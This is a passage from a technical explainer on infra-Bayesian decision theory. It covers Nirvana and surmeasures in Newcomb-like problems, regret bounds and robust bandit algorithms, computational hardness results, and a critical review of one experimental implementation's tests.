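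A reward of 1 in every round after the contradiction is weaker still, because it doesn't cancel earlier losses and is worth less the later it starts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 per round that starts after 1,000 rounds has a present value of about 0.00004. If each round is a day, Murphy loses almost nothing by having the interviewer mispredict what the candidate would do in three years' time. For any fixed delay, his loss is larger if the agent is more patient. But patience doesn't help if the predictions concern ever more distant events and the delay grows faster than the agent's patience. Appel listed this as an open problem in 2021.

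He also worked out how much a finite Nirvana can achieve. Suppose that ordinary outcomes have utilities between 0 and x, while a contradiction has a utility of 1. If each policy has an ordinary credal set, then allowing false predictions leaves the value of every policy unchanged as long as

μ(histories that contradict π′) ≥ x · d(μ, Θ(π′))

for all policies π and π′ and every distribution μ in Θ(π). Here d is the distance from μ to the nearest distribution that Θ(π′) allows, where the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A false prediction may change what happens a great deal only if the agent has a good chance of exposing it.

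In the noisy full-box problem, the agent's chance of exposing the false prediction is 0.01. The distance is 1, because the true and false predictions lead to entirely different histories. The condition therefore holds only if x is at most 0.01, so a modeller who wants the right answer in one episode has to keep all ordinary outcomes in the bottom hundredth of the scale. With a perfect Omega, the chance of exposure is zero, so no positive x satisfies the condition.

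Infinite value also causes a problem, because a single hypothesis in the agent's prior that offers any chance of infinite utility outweighs everything the other hypotheses imply. If the value is finite, the agent can weigh the hypotheses against each other.

Infinite reward alone also fails with a perfect Omega, because the probability of a contradiction is exactly zero. If an agent would take one box on seeing it full, and Murphy stores the false prediction, the agent's expected utility is infinite for every positive error rate but drops to the value of playing with an empty box when the error rate is zero. Appel and Kosoy remove this jump with surmeasures. A surmeasure is a measure with a label for each history that ends in Nirvana, marking it as possible or impossible. Histories with positive probability must be labeled possible. Those with probability zero may also be labeled possible,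 and they then count as having an infinitesimal probability.

With surmeasures, the false prediction leads to an empty box with probability one and to a full box followed by Nirvana with infinitesimal probability. Murphy avoids any option in which Nirvana is possible, so he stores the correct prediction, and the agent takes one box when it sees a full box.

Appel and Kosoy prove that every acausal hypothesis can be translated into this form and back without loss. An agent can also use the acausal hypothesis directly. If the hypothesis comes from a single policy-dependent environment, the agent then chooses the same policy as updateless decision theory. The 2020 theory can therefore represent and solve the full-box problem. The agent fails only when its hypotheses must consist of ordinary environments or Gelb's states with stored predictions, the forms best suited to learning.

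Even acausal hypotheses cannot handle some problems, such as one in which Omega rewards only eternal one-boxing. Appel and Kosoy also had no treatment of the absent-minded driver, who must turn off at the second of two identical junctions but can't remember whether he has already passed one. Their theory assumes that an agent remembers its whole history.

### Is the failure a defect?

Kosoy leans towards the view that we should not expect agents to succeed in problems that aren't pseudocausal, though she calls this debatable. Succeeding may require an agent to stick to its policy after an observation that its hypothesis rules out. An agent that learns from experience should respond by dropping that hypothesis and relying on its others. She calls an agent that sticks to its policy regardless "too updateless".

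Kosoy therefore wants to make pseudocausality part of the definition of a fair decision problem. She would give up some consistency between an agent's earlier and later judgments to keep its ability to learn. She suspects it is provable that agents can't have both in these cases, but she has not published a proof.

Her argument fits some problems better than others. In one of her examples, an agent sees a green or red light, presses one of two buttons and then plays Newcomb's game. Omega fills the opaque box if, for at least one of the buttons, the agent would take one box after seeing green and pressing that button. But the light is always red. An updateless agent plans to take one box after green and both after red, so it gets $1,001,000. This requires a firm plan for a green light, which never appears under any policy. If the agent did see green, it would have good reason to doubt everything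 it believed about the game.

In the full-box problem, a full box is impossible only for agents that would take both boxes. An agent with the best policy sees a full box every time, so its observations never give it a reason to drop its hypothesis. An agent could even find the best policy by trying each of the four possible policies for a while and comparing the results. Kosoy acknowledges that an agent can learn repeated games by blind trial and error over policies, but she considers this beside the point because a useful learner should exploit regularities in the world. Her objection is fair when episodes are long and there are billions of policies, but not when a game has only four policies to try.

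Kosoy later noted that an agent based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later version of the theory, would take one box in the repeated full-box problem but might still take both boxes in the game with the lights. She concluded that pseudocausality is not quite the right test of fairness for such agents, and left open the possibility of a test that is less strict than pseudocausality but stricter than the updateless one.

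Kosoy's argument did not persuade the commenter she gave it to, who expected learning agents to solve such problems despite the difficulties. The commenter also thought the full-box problem was more than an edge case, and took it as evidence that the Nirvana construction only gives back the answers a modeller has put into it. Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of fairness also counts against Kosoy. By their standard, the full-box problem is fair and a decision theory should get it right, because Omega responds only to what the agent would do and not to how it decides.

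Another objection is that the theory puts too much weight on whether a predictor is perfect or nearly perfect. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, a paper in *Erkenntnis*, argues that it is irrational to let a predictor's infallibility make a difference, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. The infra-Bayesian agent takes one box in Newcomb's original problem whether or not the predictor is perfect, but in the repeated full-box problem it eventually reaches the right answer at any error rate above zero and never does at zero. This sharp difference appears only when the game goes on forever, because for a fixed number of episodes the modelled losses change smoothly as the error rate falls to zero.

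Real predictors make mistakes, so the perfect case is less worrying in practice. With any error rate above zero and at least two episodes, the agent prefers to take one box when it sees a full box. But this preference can be very weak. Suppose Omega errs once in a million times, and the agent gives 10% weight to the possibility that there is no predictor and the box is full half the time. If the agent compares only the two policies that take both boxes when it sees an empty box, it will plan to take both when it sees a full box too, unless it expects to play at least 57 times.

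## What can such an agent be guaranteed to learn?

The agent in the box games knew the rules, including how Omega makes its predictions. A learning agent starts with many hypotheses and doesn't know which of them its environment satisfies. Learning theorists use regret to measure how much worse the agent does because of this ignorance.

### Regret against a hypothesis

Let V_Θ(π) be the worst-case expected utility of a policy π under a hypothesis Θ, with utility discounted by a factor γ per round and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The regret of π against Θ is

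R(π, Θ) = max { V_Θ(π′) : π′ any policy } − V_Θ(π).

The regret of a policy π on a hypothesis Θ is the gap between the best guarantee available to an agent that knows Θ holds and the guarantee that π gives. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret on every hypothesis in the class goes to zero as γ approaches 1. In this limit the agent is very patient, so the rounds it spends learning hardly matter.

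If the true environment has the property that Θ describes, the agent's true expected utility is at least V_Θ(π). When π has low regret, this bound is close to the best guarantee that Θ allows. This holds for every property in the class that is true of the environment, so in the long run the agent does at least as well as the highest of these guarantees.

In the game of betting on bits, suppose the class contains two hypotheses, "every even bit is 0" and "every odd bit is 1", and each leaves the other half of the sequence to Murphy. An agent that knows which one holds can guarantee half a unit per bit. An agent that doesn't know can bet on 0 for the even bits until one of them comes up 1, then switch to betting on 1 for the odd bits. It loses about two units by having to switch, which is negligible in a long game, so the class is learnable.

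If the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, both properties hold. The agent never has a reason to switch, and it earns half a unit per bit although it could earn a whole unit. Its regret is still close to zero, because the guarantee depends on the best single property in the class and doesn't combine properties. To be sure of a whole unit per bit, the agent needs a third hypothesis that fixes both halves of the sequence.

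An agent can also have low regret and still do terribly. If the only true property in the class lets Murphy ruin every policy, the best guarantee is zero and every policy achieves it. The value of the guarantee depends on how informative the hypotheses are, and the agent can't solve this by including every possible hypothesis. As *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes, the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory rule out a prior that treats every environment as possible.

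A more demanding standard would compare the agent with the policy that would have done best against what the environment actually did. Appel and Kosoy reject this standard in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), citing a family of robust Markov decision processes in which regret measured this way must grow exponentially with episode length. Measuring regret against the worst case avoids this problem but gives a weaker guarantee.

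### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

In Hutter's example of heaven and hell, going left has a regret of 1 against one hypothesis and going right has a regret of 1 against the other, however patient the agent is, so the class is not learnable. Credal sets don't help, because the problem arises even when each hypothesis is a single environment.

*Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* attributes the difficulty of learning by acting to such traps. It defines value-stable environments, in which, roughly, the best value can still be achieved after any finite sequence of actions. For any countable class of these environments, there is a single policy that achieves the best possible value in every environment in the class.

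That theorem is about ordinary environments, but a similar condition works for infra-Bayesian hypotheses. The simplest case is a finite class of hypotheses about episodes that don't affect one another, so a bad episode doesn't limit what the agent can achieve in later ones.

Irreversible harm prevents learning when the agent has to act to find out which hypothesis is true and the wrong action is fatal. An infra-Bayesian agent then has to rely on its prior, as a Bayesian agent does, and no theorem about long-run performance guarantees that it will avoid the fatal action. Harm that happens no matter what the agent does, like the meteor, does not prevent learning.

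### Where ordinary learners end up

Many reinforcement learners are value-based. They estimate the reward that follows each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try another. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such learners in environments that respond to the agent's policy. It proves that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are best given that the environment expects that policy.

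This can be expensive in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a learner takes one box 99% of the time and both boxes otherwise, and Omega knows these odds but can't foresee the individual choices. Omega fills the opaque box with probability 0.99 to match the learner's odds. One-boxing then earns $990,000 on average and two-boxing earns $991,000, so the learner comes to prefer two boxes. Once it takes both boxes 99% of the time, Omega fills the opaque box in only 1% of rounds. One-boxing now earns $10,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000, so the learner doesn't switch back.

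Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here, and it costs the learner nearly a million dollars a round. If Omega could also foresee the random choices, one-boxing would average $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the learner would settle on one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists, but that in some cases a learner normally cannot converge to one and so never settles down. A repeated version of Death in Damascus shows how a simple learner can fail this way. Suppose the traveller goes to the city with the better survival record 95% of the time and to the other city 5% of the time, and Death chooses between the cities with the same probabilities. While the traveller favours Aleppo, he survives 5% of his trips there and 95% of his trips to Damascus. Eventually Damascus has the better record, so he switches, and Death switches too. He survives 9.5%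 of all trips. Tossing a fair coin each time is ratifiable and would save him half the time, but he never does this because he always favours one city.

Gelb's theorem gives a better result for repeated pseudocausal problems. An infra-Bayesian agent that models the problem correctly does as well in the long run as the best policy, whether or not that policy is ratifiable. A value-based learner compares actions while the prediction stays fixed, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies along with the predictions they lead to. Aryal and colleagues cite the result about ratifiable policies as a reason to evaluate policies directly.

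The two results are not entirely comparable because they assume different agents. The value-based learner randomises in a way that the predictor can't foresee, while Gelb's agent follows a deterministic policy that the predictor can foresee completely. Gelb's agent also starts with the right model of the game, whereas an agent that might be facing any of several games has to learn which one it is in.

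### How a prior learns

If the class is learnable, an agent with a prior over it learns automatically. Let ζ(i) be the prior weight of the hypothesis Θᵢ, which must be above zero, let π* be the policy that the agent chooses, and let π be any policy that learns the class. Since π* has the highest weighted sum of guarantees, it also has the lowest weighted sum of regrets:

Σ ζ(i) R(π*, Θᵢ) ≤ Σ ζ(i) R(π, Θᵢ).

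Regret is never negative, so the regret of π* against any one hypothesis Θⱼ is at most the right-hand side divided by ζ(j). This bound goes to zero when the regrets of π do. For example, if π has regret of at most 0.0001 against every hypothesis, then π* has regret of at most 0.01 against a hypothesis with weight 0.01.

The agent only needs to maximise over its prior. It doesn't need to know π, or even how anyone could learn the class. The same theorem holds for a Bayesian agent in ordinary environments, but that agent needs realizability to benefit from it, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent only needs its prior to include a hypothesis that states a true property of the environment.

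Abraham Wald's complete class theorem also gives an argument for having a prior. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under some. The theorem shows that in ordinary statistics, under suitable conditions, every admissible policy is one that a Bayesian with some prior could choose. It requires randomised policies, which infra-Bayesian agents do not use. The table gives the guarantees of three deterministic policies under two hypotheses.

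| Policy | Under Θ₁ | Under Θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 |

All three are admissible, but no weights make C the best. It beats A only if the weight on Θ₁ is below 0.43, and it beats B only if that weight is above 0.54. An agent that could randomise would not choose C, because choosing A with probability 0.65 and B otherwise is better than C under both hypotheses.

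An agent without a coin can still justify C if it uses a-measures. It lets Murphy choose between the hypotheses and adds a constant of 0.3 to the value of every policy under Θ₂. C is then worth 0.6 under both hypotheses. The worst case is 0.3 for A and 0 for B, so the agent picks C.

The same method works for any admissible policy and any finite number of hypotheses. If the constants are chosen so that the policy has the same total under each hypothesis, another policy can have a better worst case only if it does better under every hypothesis, which admissibility rules out. So each admissible policy is optimal for some infra-Bayesian belief. The agent therefore loses no reasonable option by reasoning this way, but this result gives only weak support to any particular belief, since the constants were fitted to the policy.

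### Bandits with a credal set for each arm

None of this shows how long learning takes. Researchers usually start with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or "arms". An agent that plays in episodes can treat each policy for an episode as an arm and use a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. Its total regret grows roughly as the square root of the product of the number of arms and the number of episodes. With the 32,768 policies for a four-round episode, the agent would need about three million episodes to bring its average regret per episode down to 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

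*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives a faster method for problems with more structure. Each arm has a fixed credal set that the agent doesn't know. In every round, the agent picks an arm, and Murphy picks a distribution over outcomes from that arm's set.

In one of Kosoy's examples, the arms are settings for a city's traffic lights. The expected number of trips on one road is constant, and so is the expected total of trips to the beach and the cinema, but the split between them changes unpredictably. The agent has to learn the two constants but doesn't have to predict the split, because the worst case for any setting is that everyone going to the beach or the cinema takes whichever of those two roads has the longer wait.

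The algorithm, IUCB, works in cycles:

1. Among the hypotheses that still fit the data, find the one with the highest guarantee.
2. Play the arm that is best under that hypothesis, again and again, until the average outcome is informative enough to rule out a substantial part of the remaining set.
3. Discard the hypotheses that fit this average badly, and start again.

The agent assumes that the most favorable hypothesis holds and that the worst outcome it allows will happen. If the hypothesis is true, the agent gets at least the reward it expected. If the agent gets less, the outcomes must conflict with the hypothesis, and the agent learns from them.

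Kosoy proves that the expected regret over N rounds is at most of the order of

(R / S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + D_Z² × C,

ignoring logarithmic factors. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of independent linear constraints that a hypothesis puts on the expected outcome, R measures the size of the hypotheses in a suitable scale, and C is the range of the reward. S is the sine of an angle, and it is small when the constraints only graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes. The number of arms doesn't appear, so there may be infinitely many. Average regret falls in proportion to 1/√N, which means that a hundred times as many rounds cut it to a tenth.

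The proof assumes that each credal set consists of the distributions whose expected outcome satisfies certain linear equations, that the reward is a convex and not too steep function of the outcome, and that the hypotheses form a low-dimensional linear family. The restriction to equations matters most because it excludes natural hypotheses such as "this arm's average reward is at least 0.7". Kosoy reports that simple problems with such inequalities often have poor regret bounds.

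### A general theory of regret

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory from bandits to almost any repeated decision. In their framework, a hypothesis assigns a credal set over observations to each decision. A decision can be a whole policy for an episode, in which case the observation is everything that happens in it. Repeated games with a predictor also fit this definition, although the paper doesn't work through one.

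Their main tool is a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which other researchers had developed for ordinary probabilities. Suppose the agent has a forecast of what will follow each decision. A hypothesis that conflicts with the forecast is easy to test, so the agent can tolerate some regret against it for a while. The dangerous hypotheses are those the agent's decisions can't distinguish from the forecast. The coefficient measures the regret the agent must still risk against hypotheses within distance ε of the forecast, even if it chooses its decisions as well as possible.

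Distance has a direction here. A hypothesis is close to the forecast if its credal set nearly contains the forecast, even if the set also contains very different distributions. The total regret over T rounds is then at most

2T × (coefficient at ε) + (total over-optimism of the forecasts) + 2Tδ,

where δ is the chance that the forecasting method fails. The distance ε is √(β/T), and β limits the total inaccuracy of the forecasts. Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if regret grows no faster than some power of T below 1. This is possible if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the forecasting errors grow slowly enough. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, it is impossible.

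The forecasts come from an imitation prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor whose initial wealth is its prior weight. Suppose the market gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, and one hypothesis allows only chances of 80% or more. Its bettor bets as if the chance were 80%, the allowed value closest to the market's. Under Appel and Kosoy's rule, heads multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.32 and tails multiplies it by 0.68. If a hypothesis allows any chance from 40% to 60%, the market's 50% is within its range, so its bettor doesn't bet and its wealth stays the same.

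The algorithm sets its forecast so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which limits how much any one bettor can win. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor makes money whenever the forecast contradicts it, so such contradictions must be limited. With 99% probability, the total inaccuracy is at most about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million.

One more bettor prevents a problem that doesn't arise with ordinary probabilities. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an arm yields a reward of at least 0.7, and the arm actually yields 0.8, but the market keeps predicting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, but the agent expects too much. The extra bettor bets that rewards will be lower than the forecast, and it profits until the forecast comes down.

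For linear bandits, this theory gives a regret bound that grows with the dimension of the hypothesis space, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound grew with its square. The theory also covers robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of length H, where the regret bound over T episodes is on the order of H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Once the two results are adjusted to the same reward scale, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds about S⁷A, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions.

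### Can an agent compute it?

Appel and Kosoy's bounds are in terms of rounds of experience and don't cover computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the first case with an efficient algorithm. "Robust bandits" is the newer name for bandits with a credal set for each arm. In the paper's special case, the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that stay clear of the edge of the outcome ball.

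The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen so far. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, after adding a penalty that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid less attractive to Murphy. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome is too far from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid to include the new combination. These enlargements are rare because their number grows only with the logarithm of T.

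Total regret over T rounds is of order √T, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. A simpler version that plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds has regret of order T^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, the simpler version's regret over a million rounds would be 10,000 instead of 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak had proved the weaker bound mostly themselves, and credit OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with the improvement.

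Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless many other problems that seem intractable can also be solved efficiently.

| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Efficient |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Efficient, by treating the corners as separate arms |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| General polytope | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
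| Ball | Ball | Trilinear | NP-hard |

The third row is the most worrying for the wider theory because agents in infra-Bayesian decision theory usually receive observations from a finite list of outcomes, and a simplex is the set of all probability distributions over such a list. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, so particular families of hypotheses may still be manageable. In all three hard cases, though, the agent can't find the best arm efficiently even when it knows which hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard, so a fast planner would not be enough to make learning efficient.

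Kosoy had earlier described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a goal rather than a concrete algorithm. She thought it very likely that an algorithm with a good regret bound existed for partially observed problems, in which the agent sees only part of the state. Gelb's models are partially observed because the agent cannot see the stored prediction.

The later work partly resolves the doubt about whether the desideratum is achievable. Algorithms with good regret bounds exist for substantial classes of hypotheses, and one class has an efficient algorithm. But the bounds for Markov decision processes assume that the agent observes the state, and in October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak still listed efficient learning in that setting as future work. An efficient algorithm for the general partially observed case is further off, because planning in partially observed problems is PSPACE-hard even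 with ordinary probabilities and known rules. Any efficient method will have to restrict the hypotheses or produce only approximate plans.

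## What happened when such an agent was built and tested?

For its first five years, infra-Bayesianism consisted mostly of definitions and theorems. In *52. Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles* (2025), a blogger reports that leading researchers showed little interest in implementation and preferred to prove regret bounds. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues released a workshop paper with what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation. This appears to be the only implementation with published results. Twelve joint first authors wrote the paper with a mentor under SPAR, a mentoring scheme for AI safety research.

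### How the program chooses

The program stores the agent's beliefs as the corner points of an infradistribution. Each corner point is an a-measure, which in principle covers endless histories, so the program needs a compact way to write it down. For a slot machine that pays 1 or 0, it uses a list of possible payout rates pᵢ with weights cᵢ, and it reduces the history to the number of pulls N and the number of rewards R. The probability of any particular sequence of results is then

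Σ cᵢ pᵢᴿ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻ᴿ.

The order of the results doesn't matter because the rounds are independent. A modeller can combine hypotheses with weights, leave the choice between them to Murphy, or nest one kind of mixture inside the other.

In each round the agent does the following:

1. It goes through a grid of candidate policies. With two actions, a policy is just a probability of taking the first one.
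2. It values each policy under every stored a-measure and keeps the lowest value.
3. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest, draws an action from that policy, and passes both the policy and the action to the environment.
4. It observes the result, applies the infra-Bayesian update to every a-measure and renormalises.

The environment receives the agent's policy, so it can contain a predictor. The predictor has access to the probability of each action but not to which action is drawn. The program therefore gives the agent a private source of random bits, which Appel and Kosoy had declined to assume for an embedded agent.

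### A check against Bayes' rule

The first test compared the infra-Bayesian agent with an ordinary Bayesian learner on four two-armed bandits. Both agents started with the same grid of payout rates, all equally likely, and the infra-Bayesian agent held them in a single a-measure. With the same random seeds, the two agents made identical choices and had identical regret.

The agents should match, since Murphy has only one a-measure to choose from. The test usefully checks the program's ordinary probability calculations, but it can't detect mistakes in the new parts. For example, if the program computed the constant wrongly, renormalisation would subtract the wrong number again and the agents would still match.

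### Two arms with unknown odds

In the second test, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The environment sets both probabilities each round, using a method that the agent doesn't know and that may be hostile. The first arm's expected payoff is at least 0.3 a round and the second's is at least 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second.

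The infra-Bayesian agent's regret is largest when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, where it loses 0.3 a round. An agent that always pulls the first arm can lose up to 0.5 a round, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. In this sense the infra-Bayesian agent beat its classical rivals, which were Bayesians that Aryal and colleagues had made certain of one corner of the permitted range. Only the corner at 0.7 and 0.4 leads a Bayesian to the first arm. The other three lead to the second, as does a uniform prior over the whole range, which gives the arms averages of 0.5 and 0.6. A rival certain of a single pair of probabilities is a weak opponent, though Aryal and colleagues say they only meant to illustrate how a Bayesian's choice depends on her prior.

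The test also compares agents by regret, although the infra-Bayesian agent uses maximin, which maximises guaranteed reward. An agent that pulled the first arm with probability 3/8 would have an expected regret of at most 0.1875 a round, compared with 0.3 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Its guaranteed reward would be lower, at about 0.36 compared with 0.4.

The agents in this test do not learn. Even if the first arm gives higher rewards for a thousand rounds, the infra-Bayesian agent ignores it. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that a hostile mechanism might be making that arm look attractive. But the agent doesn't have to ignore the data to be safe. A standard algorithm for adversarial bandits earns almost as much in the long run as the best single arm would have, provided the environment can't foresee its random choices. The second arm always averages at least 0.4, so this algorithm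 also averages at least 0.4, minus an amount that shrinks with time, and it switches to the first arm if that arm keeps giving higher rewards. An infra-Bayesian agent could learn to do the same, but its prior would need more hypotheses, such as one in which the reward rates stay fixed.

### Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor

For the third test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. One-boxing therefore pays 10 or 0, and two-boxing 11 or 1. The agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α expects one-boxing with probability

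q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

This equals α for an agent that always takes one box and 1 − α for an agent that never does. The opaque box is worth 10q on average whatever the agent takes, and two-boxing adds 1, so the policy's expected reward is

10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The reward rises with p when 20α is greater than 11, so when accuracy is above 0.55. Below that, always taking both boxes is best. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. The threshold is higher than the 0.5005 in the usual version of the problem because the guaranteed payoff is a tenth of the prize instead of a thousandth. In the simulations, the agent chose the optimal policy at each accuracy tested.

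The worst-case rule does not affect this result. The program starts with the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and it has nothing to update. Each policy has one expected value, so the minimum over the agent's beliefs is that value. The agent takes one box because it compares whole policies and the modeller told it how the prediction depends on them. A Bayesian program with the same formula for q would make the same choices.

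Aryal and colleagues say that an evidential agent would also take one box here, but for the wrong reason, since it misrepresents the causal structure. The test does not distinguish between the two agents' reasons. The program also doesn't need Nirvana or missing probability, because it calculates q directly from the policy under consideration. The test therefore provides little evidence about the device infra-Bayesian theory uses to represent a predictor inside an environment that receives only actions.

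If the agent didn't know the accuracy α, Murphy could choose its value. Suppose the agent knows only that α is between 0.5 and 1. The table gives the expected reward of three policies.

| Accuracy | Always one box | Always two boxes | One box half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Worst case | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |

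An agent that takes one box half the time expects $5.50 however accurate the predictor is, and no other policy guarantees as much. An infra-Bayesian agent that can randomise would choose this policy. A Bayesian who considers every accuracy in the range equally likely would always take one box and expect $7.50. The Bayesian's guarantee is only $5, but against a perfect predictor she earns $10, while the infra-Bayesian agent still expects $5.50. This version would at least have tested the worst-case rule, though it is far from obvious that the rule would have done better.

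Aryal and colleagues add that the same approach finds the best policies in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, where some versions require the agent to randomise.

### The trap

The fourth test is the only one in which the agent both learns and faces a choice that Murphy can affect. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only possible outcomes. In a risky world, the arm with the higher chance of reward is a trap that occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm has the higher chance of reward, but lets Murphy decide whether the world is safe.

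The infra-Bayesian agent is compared with Bayesian agents that have a definite prior for the risky world. Some are greedy, taking the action with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior and doing what is best under it. Regret is measured against an agent that knows which world it is in.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
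|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

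The regret figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which the trap has a 1% chance of going off each time. A pull of the trapped arm is then worth 0.7 − 10, or −9.3, on average, while a pull of the other arm is worth 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median of 9.6 equals the regret from one such pull, and the badly informed greedy Bayesian's median of 609.6 equals the regret from between 63 and 64.

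At first the infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to prefer either arm, so it picks one at random. If that arm yields 1, it is 70% likely to be the better arm, which in a risky world is the trap. Pulling it again there has an expected value of about −6.4, compared with about −2.6 for the other arm, so the agent switches. In effect, it looks for the arm that yields less and keeps pulling it.

The greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior, by contrast, finds the better arm and keeps pulling it until a catastrophe proves that the world is risky. An agent that behaved this way in a risky world would suffer a catastrophe in about 63% of runs, close to the 65% in the table. Thompson sampling hardly helps. Its median is a little lower, but the confidence intervals for the two medians overlap almost completely.

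The paper's most striking result, the gap between 9.6 and 609.6, depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. Avoiding the better arm loses 0.4 per pull if the world is safe, and pulling it loses 9.6 if the world is risky. A greedy Bayesian therefore avoids the better arm whenever it gives the risky world a probability above 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4%. A Bayesian that gave the two kinds of world equal probability would also have avoided the trap. The experiments include no prior between 1% and 99%, so they compare the infra-Bayesian agent only with a Bayesian whose prior is right and one that gives 1% probability to something that is true 99% of the time.

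When nearly every world is safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution leads to high regret. Its median regret of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. That arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so the agent never gathers the evidence that would make it less cautious. It does avoid every catastrophe, but the Bayesian agent with the correct 1% prior has lower mean regret, even counting its losses in the rare risky worlds, which add only about 6 to that mean.

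The comparison also depends on the length of the runs. An agent that acted on the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with the data, as Kosoy's bandit algorithm does, would treat the world as safe until a catastrophe occurred. In a risky world, that would take 100 pulls on average and lose the agent about 960. The agent built by Aryal and colleagues plans for a risky world from the start, so in a safe world it keeps losing 0.4 a round, which adds up to 960 after 2,400 rounds. Runs of 100 rounds therefore favour its caution. A catastrophe that ended the run would also favour it, since no agent could then learn from the catastrophe.

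Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. They reply that classical bounds assume the learner can settle on a ratifiable policy, which Bell and colleagues showed is not always possible. This defence applies to games with predictors, but not to the trap bandit, which has no predictor and where a classical learner can settle on such a policy.

### What the tests leave out

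The paper presents infra-Bayesianism as a remedy for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world, but only the interval test uses a world that the agent's hypothesis leaves partly undescribed, and the agent learns nothing in that test. In the trap bandit, both agents' hypotheses include the true world. Even the badly wrong prior gives it a probability of 1%, and the Bayesian agent corrects itself after the first catastrophe. It loses heavily because that probability is small and the run is short. This problem differs from the one in the coin example, where no amount of data could teach the agent the pattern.

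All four problems are also stateless, so the agent sees nothing within a round before it acts. This excludes XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging and the transparent boxes, the problems in which infra-Bayesian and evidential agents choose differently. The program has no equivalent of the hidden state that stores the prediction in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*. Aryal and colleagues say that work on multi-step decisions is under way. Their program also handles only finite outcomes, non-negative measures and small sets of hypotheses, and they leave open how to combine it with the function approximation that large learning systems use. Policies that respond to observations are harder to search than a grid over one probability, because they need a separate entry for every situation that could arise.

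None of the tests isolates the update rule either. To isolate it, the experimenters would have to compare the agent with one that applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, on a problem where the two should disagree. Appel and Kosoy's coin problem with two payment rules is small enough for this test, but the program would have to let the agent see the coin before it answers.

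## How much of the problem of embedded agency does this solve?

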